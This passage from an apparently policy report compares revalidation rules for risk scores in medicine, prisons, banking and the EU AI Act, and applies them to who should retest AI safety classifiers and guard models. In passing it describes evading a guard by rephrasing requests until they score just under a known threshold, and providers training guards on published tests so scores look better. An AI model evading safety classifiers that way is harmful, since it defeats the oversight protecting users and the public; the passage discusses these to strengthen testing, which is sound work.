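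A predetermined change control plan has three parts, which describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

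Suppose a company sells a sepsis score and plans to retrain it every year with the same inputs. Its plan could require a test on 20,000 later hospital visits, with an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. If next year's version has an AUROC of 0.83 and a slope of 0.95, the company can release it without a new submission. If the slope is 0.7, the company can't release that version under the plan. Adding doctors' notes as an input would require a new submission, because the plan covers only the old inputs.

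This is close to the pre-set pass criteria described in the previous section, with a regulator checking them before the maker knows the results. But a change control plan applies only when the maker changes the model, so a maker that never updates its model never has to run the plan's tests. An unchanged model can still become miscalibrated, as EuroSCORE did when it came to predict 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but slowly worsening calibration may never produce a single event that anyone would report.

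In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. The request doesn't oblige makers to monitor their devices. Covington (2025) reports that it describes ongoing, systematic monitoring as increasingly relevant. The FDA asked about ways to manage "performance drift, such as detecting changes in input and output" (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). One of the six groups of questions covers what should trigger a response and what that response should be, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025.

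### Prisons: a yearly test required by statute

The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, requires the US Attorney General to review, statistically validate and publish the federal prison system's risk assessment every year. The review must also compare reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups. The Attorney General must then make any revisions they consider appropriate, including updates to ensure that disparities are "reduced to the greatest extent possible" (GovInfo's compilation of the Act). The Act doesn't say which statistical measures to use or what result would count as a failure.

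The risk score, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison, completed programmes and other items. Men and women each have one score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. General reoffending means any return to federal custody or new arrest within three years of release, apart from most traffic offences. The points place each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

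Prisoners with eligible offences earn ten days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes. Those at minimum or low risk on both scores can earn five more days. Over a year of programmes, a prisoner rated medium instead of low earns about two months less credit.

### Errors in the score

The Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, two outside researchers who had not developed the score, to review it. Their findings appear in the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

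They found three items with the wrong points and one wrong cut-off between risk levels. There were also errors in the data that the developers had used to calculate the weights:

- The developers had counted programmes that prisoners took part in, when the item was supposed to count programmes they completed.
- They had counted every day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme.
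- They had used prisoners' ages at release, while prison staff score their ages at assessment.

When the reviewers corrected the data, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About 11% of the men and 10% of the women then in custody would have had a different risk level. The change would have moved 5,130 men, or 4.2%, across the boundary between low and medium risk, which determines the extra credit.

The faulty version had reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, so its ranking results did not reveal these errors. Hester and Labrecque found them by examining the data and code. An auditor who gets only a safety classifier's scores and the correct labels could miss similar mistakes.

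The department postponed the validation until it had corrected the score, so the first yearly review contained no validation of the corrected tool. The National Institute of Justice published the results in December 2021 in its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. By then the Bureau had reassessed 1,745 people whose risk level was affected by the wrong points and cut-off. The version with corrected weights, PATTERN 1.3, came into use in April 2022, 15 months after the first review.

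The second review also reports that staff had filled in the assessments by hand, and that for more than 20% of people in custody, the recorded risk level differed from the one a computer calculated from the Bureau's data. The validation studies use computer-calculated scores, so they show how well PATTERN predicts reoffending when nobody makes a mistake in filling it in. The hand-completed assessments that affected prisoners in 2020 may have predicted it less accurately.

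### Accuracy and differences between groups

The latest published results are in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The reviewers calculated scores for 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019 and followed them for three years. The AUROCs for scores from each person's last assessment before release were between 0.745 and 0.776. The reviewers call any value of at least 0.714 strong.

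A "strong" AUROC gives little information about the accuracy of decisions based on the scores. The violence score for women had an AUROC of 0.745, which counts as strong. If we treat medium and high risk as a positive prediction, the score missed 76% of the women who went on to reoffend violently. Of the women it flagged, 18% reoffended violently.

PATTERN gives points instead of probabilities, so the reviewers couldn't calculate an O:E ratio. They tested calibration by comparing people from different groups who had the same score. Compared with white men who had the same general score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend and Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Relative to white men, PATTERN therefore overpredicted risk for Black and Hispanic men and underpredicted it for Native American men. The results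 for women were similar. Black and Hispanic women were 7.9 and 4.4 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely.

The review also gives the number of people who reoffended at each risk level. The percentages below, for men and general reoffending, come from those counts:

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
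| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium, but only the men rated low could get the extra credit, and only if their violence score was also low enough. The figures for Native American men are based on 459 people rated low risk but only 34 rated minimum risk.

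The gap in PATTERN's calibration between Black and white men has grown. The reviewers found no significant difference among men released in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, but the score overpredicted Black men's risk relative to white men's by 2% for 2016, 3% for 2017 and 6.6% for 2019. The reviewers used the same version of the score throughout, so this is drift, and it affected one group's calibration while the overall ranking stayed fairly good. They think changes in the groups' arrest rates may have contributed. Those changes can't fully explain the overprediction for Black women, because PATTERN already overpredicted their risk in the data used to develop it.

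### Why the department has not corrected the disparities

People with the same PATTERN score have reoffended at different rates depending on their group. The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN, but as of August 2024 it had no correction for them. An earlier change to the cut-offs between risk levels had reduced the score's racial impact without eliminating the differences.

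The two scores err in opposite directions, which complicates any correction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to reoffend violently than white men with the same violence score, so correcting both scores would lower Black men's general scores and raise their violence scores. The prison system uses whichever score gives the higher risk level. Of all 18,463 men rated medium or high overall, only 2,445, or 13%, had that rating because of the general score alone. Correcting only the general score could therefore move at most 13% of them into the group that gets extra credit.

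People also disagree about what makes a risk score fair. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men medium or high risk. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for each group. The Act calls for comparing reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners, which is closer to calibration within groups than to equal error rates. A score that met this standard could still wrongly flag a larger share of one group than of another.

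The outcome PATTERN predicts, arrest, may also be biased, because arrests depend on policing as well as on what people do. If policing explains part of the gap, recalibrating the score to match arrests more closely would build that bias into it. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconviction instead of arrest. As of the 2024 review, it was unclear when the data would be ready.

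### Late reviews and no test in use

The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists four reviews of PATTERN, from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, at intervals of 11, 15 and 17 months. As of January 2026, another 17 months later, it listed no newer review. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office to oversee the First Step Act. The announcement includes evaluating programmes and monitoring compliance with the statute among the office's duties, but doesn't mention validating PATTERN.

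None of the four reviews tested PATTERN on people released while it was in use. Everyone in the validation samples left prison by September 2019, before staff began using the score, and the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards. The next group, released between October 2019 and September 2020, would be the first to include people whose scores could have affected their release or changed the outcomes PATTERN predicts, for example by encouraging them to complete programmes. The reviewers warn that the pandemic will make this group's results hard to interpret.

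Part of the delay is unavoidable because a three-year outcome takes three years to observe. Most safety classifiers don't have this limitation, since a reviewer can label a request the day it arrives.

### Banks: independent challenge, but no fixed interval

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to detect money laundering and to estimate losses. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance that became a standard reference on how to check these models. The regulators called for a review of each model at least once a year, generally by people who had not developed it and had no stake in the result.

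In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps most of the method. A bank should generally validate a model before first use, then monitor whether it still works as products, clients and markets change. It should compare the model's outputs with what happened. If the differences exceed the bank's own limits, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. If an urgent need forces the bank to use a model before validation, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

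The guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that the people who question a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. But it no longer prescribes a particular structure. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

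The main changes are to how often banks validate their models and how binding the guidance is. Banks now decide how often to validate a model based on its purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

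The section on vendor models applies closely to commercial moderation services. Even if a vendor keeps its code, data and methods secret, the bank should validate the product, or have someone else do it, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. By this standard, a company that buys a moderation model would have to test it on labelled cases from its own traffic.

The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving, so it excludes a bank's customer chatbot. It does cover other AI models, which could include a small classifier that scores the chatbot's messages. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a guard model, which is a language model but may output only a verdict. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

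### The EU AI Act: monitoring that has yet to begin

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor it after release. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Act sets no interval for these checks because the monitoring is meant to be continuous. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct it or, if necessary, disable, withdraw or recall it.

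The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The leasing industry association Leaseurope reports that the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, Article 72 has little practical effect, because the requirements that providers would monitor against do not yet apply. The amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

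Most guard models and moderation filters will probably fall outside Article 72 even after those dates. The Act classifies stand-alone systems as high-risk based on their use. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes certain uses in law enforcement, migration and the courts, but not content moderation in general. A filter that stops a general-purpose chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is therefore not high-risk by itself, although its failure could do far more harm than a badly scored exam.

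There are at least three ways a safety classifier or risk score could still be covered:

- A company could build a filter into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider would then have to monitor the system as a whole, including the effect of the filter.
- A monitor that stops an AI-controlled machine from injuring workers could count as a safety component of a regulated product.
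- A score that prison authorities use to predict reoffending would probably be on the list, so a European version of PATTERN would need this monitoring.

The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers may use classifiers to do this, but the rules don't prescribe a test for those classifiers or a testing interval.

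### Has required revalidation improved the scores?

The four regimes differ most in who can see the results:

| | Who tests | How often | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change control plans | The maker | Before each planned update | Mainly the maker; the FDA reviews the plan in advance | The plan does not permit the update |
| PATTERN | Researchers hired by the Justice Department | Yearly by law, every 11 to 17 months in practice | Everyone | The Attorney General decides on revisions |
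| US bank guidance | The bank or an outside party | The bank decides | The bank and its supervisors | The bank considers recalibrating or replacing the model |
| Article 72 of the EU AI Act | The provider | Continuously, once the requirements apply | The provider and, on request, the authorities | The provider must correct, disable or withdraw the system |

No regime combines a fixed interval between revalidations, a tester independent of the organisation that uses the score, publication of the results, and a defined consequence for failing. PATTERN comes closest, but the department that runs the prisons also chooses and pays the reviewers. Their reports still criticise the score, and they have also published in a journal (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*).

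Only PATTERN has a public series of results that could show whether required revalidation improved a score. Revalidation clearly led to corrections. The first review, about 18 months after the score's release and within a year of its first use, found errors that affected thousands of prisoners' risk levels. By comparison, the first of the outside studies of Epic's sepsis model described earlier came three years after that model's release.

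There is much less evidence that PATTERN's predictions improved. The faulty version had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, and the corrected version had AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.776 in the latest review. The lower figures don't show that the corrections made the score worse, because the two sets of figures come from people released in different years and the earlier set used wrongly coded data. A fair comparison would apply both versions, as staff actually score them, to the same people.

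The corrections made little difference to calibration between groups. The reviewers found much the same disparities in the older version of PATTERN and concluded that version 1.3 had neither solved nor worsened the problem. The gap for Black men grew in each later group of released prisoners for which they gave a figure. The department measured and published that gap, as the law required, but nearly three years after the December 2021 review first reported the trend, the department was still looking for a way to reduce the gap.

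## Who should revalidate AI safety classifiers?

Few existing rules cover safety classifiers, so for now companies mostly decide for themselves who retests them. The work could fall to the developer of the classifier, the company that deploys it, an independent auditor or a public body. They can see different things:

| | Developer | Deployer | Independent auditor | Public body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
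| Weights and activations | All of them | Only if it runs the classifier itself | What the client allows | What a law or agreement allows |
| Traffic | What passes through its service, if its terms let it read this | Its own | Samples from the client | Usually none |
| Labels | Many, under the developer's policy | Few, under its own policy | Its own, if someone pays for them | Its own, including secret ones for dangerous subjects |
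| Incidents | Those its customers report | Its own | Those the client discloses | Those that companies have to report |

One company can be both developer and deployer, as Google is when it puts probes into Gemini. That company then has the most complete information, but outsiders have to take its word for the result of the revalidation.

### What each one can judge and what it stands to gain

A developer knows which texts it trained the classifier on, so it can keep them out of the test, and it can retrain a classifier that fails. But it is badly placed to decide what a customer's policy should allow. It also has a commercial interest in a good result, which helps sell the product and avoids a possible delay to the release. Developers' figures can be too favourable, as Epic's were for its first sepsis model, but they are not always. For the second version, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to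 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92. However, Wong and colleagues got Epic's figures from a video call with two people at the company, a source that a hospital comparing products cannot look up.

Deadlines add to the pressure on developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report on OpenAI in the months before the Hugging Face incident. According to company emails, executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks.

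Deployers know their users and their policy, and they hear complaints first. But they bear a smaller share of the harm from misses than from false alarms. A false alarm annoys a customer, while a missed request for help with fraud usually hurts a stranger who never finds out which chatbot was involved. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but only a twenty-fifth of that harm falls on the deployer. The threshold that minimizes total expected harm is then 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%, but the one that minimizes the deployer's share is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A deployer could therefore approve, in good faith, a classifier that misses far more than the public would accept.

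Independent auditors have experience with sampling and evidence, but they see only what the client shows them, and the client usually pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an auditor can agree to a narrow scope and report a favourable result that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. An auditor hired to test only English would have passed the probe in the earlier worked example, even though it missed 24% of harmful prompts in Swahili. Desai adds that some evaluators understand attacks on models and others understand internal controls, but neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything.

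Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited auditors, but she could still be right about the incentives. Another auditor makes the related point in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without a credible market, careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

A public body earns nothing when a classifier passes, and it can compare companies that would never share their data with each other. Its weaknesses are expertise and politics. According to Duball, President Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into AI models because they are so complex. Complexity is less of a problem for classifiers, because a tester needs only labelled texts and the classifier's scores for them to measure error rates, although this would not reveal coding mistakes like those in PATTERN.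 The political problem is harder to solve, because a government that wants its AI companies to succeed, or uses their products itself, has reasons to welcome good results.

### Does every deployer need its own test?

Wong and colleagues conclude that every institution using Epic's sepsis model should validate it locally, since the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. The same reasoning applies to guard models, because deployers differ in traffic and policies. Swaminathan and colleagues, however, consider it unrealistic to run separate studies at some 5,000 American hospitals. They also suggest that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris, so even a study for each country could miss important differences.

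One of their examples shows how finding the cause of an error can replace local studies. A model of death after a heart attack, built on patients in a clinical trial, underestimated the risk of patients outside the trial. People in such trials tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses, so any hospital can expect the same error without doing its own study. Similarly, Google's researchers have shown that a probe that averages over tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt, so others who deploy such probes don't need to rediscover the problem.

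The cost also depends on what counts as one deployer. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2 of Epic's model, but they belonged to only 95 organisations. Large organisations also have plenty of cases. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 patient visits with sepsis in two months.

A small firm receives far fewer harmful messages. Suppose a company with ten employees runs a homework helper on a hosted guard model, and users send it 200,000 messages a month. If one in 10,000 is harmful, 20 harmful messages arrive each month. To find the minimum of 100 needed for validation, the firm would have to read five months of traffic. That is a million messages, which would take over 8,000 hours to read. If the provider then changed the guard, the firm could rescore any harmful messages it had already found, but it would not have had the staff time to find enough of them.

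Checking for false alarms takes much less work. The firm can store 5,000 ordinary messages with their scores and rescore them after every change. A sample of that size will usually contain one harmful message or none, so the firm has to read only the messages that the guard flags. If the old version flagged 0.1% of messages, the firm should expect about five flags. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in fewer than one test in 4,000. An update that multiplied false alarms by 15, as one did in Shire and Kim's experiments, would produce about 75, which someone could read in 40 minutes. If the provider doesn't announce its changes, the firm can rescore the sample every week.

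The firm can also check whether the guard fits its policy. Staff can write a few dozen messages that the firm's rules and the provider's rules treat differently, such as a pupil's question about drugs for a biology essay, and see how the guard classifies them.

Small deployers can therefore test for false alarms and policy fit themselves, as supporters of local validation want. But the objection about cost and sample size does apply to testing for missed harm.

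### Pooling results and announcing changes

Deployers could pool their data to estimate how often a guard misses harmful messages. Suppose 50 small firms each have eight harmful messages, found through random audits and user reports rather than the guard's flags. If the guard misses one of a firm's eight, that firm's estimated miss rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 47%. If the firms pool their messages and the guard misses 40 of the 400, the estimate is 10%, with an interval from 7% to 13%, provided the firms are alike.

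The firms wouldn't have to share any messages. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system analysed its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. AI deployers could do the same, but they would have to label harm under a common policy as well as their own. Otherwise the pooled miss rate would mix the guard's errors with disagreements about what counts as harm.

The pool should report results by language, length and subject as well as by firm, because an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. A new deployer could then look up results for the conditions that match its own product, which is close to what Swaminathan and colleagues want from medical research.

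None of this helps if the provider changes the guard the day after the test. A provider could announce each new version 30 days ahead, run both versions during that time, and publish how much scores changed on a fixed set of texts. The homework firm would then have a month to rescore its 5,000 messages and choose a new threshold. In an emergency, such as a new attack that already works, the provider would have to update at once and announce the change afterwards.

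### What keeps outsiders out

Privacy is a serious obstacle, because measuring missed harm means reading conversations that the classifier did not flag. To limit exposure, an auditor's program can draw the sample on the company's computers and the company's reviewers can label it, so that only the counts need to leave the company. Since the auditor would then depend on the company's labels, it should check them by relabeling a small random part of the sample itself, on the company's premises and with names removed.

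Companies also keep thresholds secret so that attackers can't aim just below them. A threshold is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores, and most products don't show them to users. But anyone can buy access to a hosted guard model. An attacker who knows that a product uses that model and blocks at 0.7 can rephrase a request until it scores 0.69. Auditors can use the threshold under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

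Some tests require dangerous material that few auditors should hold. Testing a classifier for biological weapons, for example, requires realistic requests and, if the classifier reads replies, realistic answers. A public body could keep this material, but sending it to a hosted classifier would also give it to the provider. The provider could instead install a copy of the classifier on the public body's secure computers. This is feasible for a guard model, but a probe works only with the activations of the model it guards, so the provider would have to hand over the whole model or let officials run the test on its premises.

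Finally, a provider can train its guard on a published test. Suppose this cuts the guard's miss rate on the test's 500 prompts from 10% to 1%, but the guard still misses 10% of new prompts. The published result then no longer measures how well the guard handles prompts it hasn't seen. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the prompts secret and replacing some of them every round. If the guard misses five of 500 old prompts and 50 of 500 new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. Testers still need to keep some prompts for several rounds, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the miss rate comes from the guard or from the new prompts.

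### Where matters stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, none of the main commitments and proposals on outside testing set an interval or a pass mark for retesting classifiers in use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closest to specifying who should revalidate safety classifiers ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have an internal team to check that its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that an external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. The controls apply during both training and deployment, and a classifier that detects misuse could reasonably count as one of them.

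On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone having retested a classifier.

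Desai criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She mentions a more specific scheme, in which the American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC combine an audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would leave a change undetected for six weeks on average. Desai also warns that smaller firms won't be able to take part if such assessments become too expensive.

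The other complaint is about enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the companies and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Liability would give companies a reason to find failures early, though it could also discourage them from keeping test results that a court might read. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as only a start.

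Anthropic's chief executive proposed binding rules on 30 November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends partly on developers' safeguards and how they test them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the rules would require government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Licensing could fill the gap that Desai describes. Companies would also have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices and risk controls.

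The proposed tests and risk assessments focus on new models, so they could miss a classifier that gets worse between releases. Embedded evaluators are more likely to catch this because they stay inside the company and could look at audits, alarms and threshold changes as they happen. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But these evaluators could see a classifier only at the company that hosts them, not at the thousands of firms that might use it.

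Amodei's critics doubt that he should shape the rules. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposals partly answer this, since they give the testing to government or licensed outsiders, and Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. But an industry leader could still favour tests that its smaller competitors can't afford. Politics may matter more than either argument, as Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his call for regulation met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

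The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, includes some companies that are not in the White House accord. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists ten companies and six countries, including France, Canada and Bahrain. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Mistral, offer moderation models to other developers. The text, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

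According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power. A shutdown mechanism helps only after someone has noticed a failure, and a classifier may start to miss more harm without any visible sign. The signatories could also alert each other to attacks, since an attack on one company's classifier would be a good reason for the others to test theirs.

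Public bodies have so far done more to test models and collect information than to retest classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute studied Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, when there was no user traffic to measure drift on. California's 2025 law SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. Under this approach, a company could include regular classifier tests in its risk management, and the state could check whether it ran them.

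### A possible division of duties

The division below is a judgement based on the arguments above. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Task | Who should do it | Who should check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure error rates by category of harm and language before each new version | Developer | Licensed auditor |
| Announce changes and keep the old version running for a time | Developer | Deployers, through their contracts |
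| Set the threshold and test for false alarms and policy fit | Deployer | Licensed auditor, for large deployers only |
| Measure missed harm in use | Large deployers on their own, small ones in a pool | Public body |
| Run secret tests for weapons and other extreme harms | Public body | Outside reviewers with security clearance |
| License auditors and collect incident reports | Public body | Legislature |

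Developers get the largest share of the work because they can repair a classifier for all its customers at once and spread the cost across them. The outside check is needed mainly because developers have an interest in a good result. Developers could pay fees to the public body, which would then choose the auditor, so that the auditor depends less on its client. The auditor should draw its own samples and publish what it left out of the test.

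An industry association or a university could run the pool for small deployers. The provider shouldn't, because it would be collecting evidence against its own product. A small firm can rely on the pooled miss rate if rates differ little between deployers with similar languages, inputs and subjects. If they differ as much as the sepsis model's results did between hospitals, the public body would have to pay for local tests wherever a miss could do serious harm.

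Parts of this division don't need a new law. Deployers can ask for notice of changes in their next contracts, a group of them can start a pool, and the companies that signed the accord can put classifier retests into the standards due on 31 January. Compulsory access for a public body, and the power to suspend a product whose classifier fails, would need a new law.
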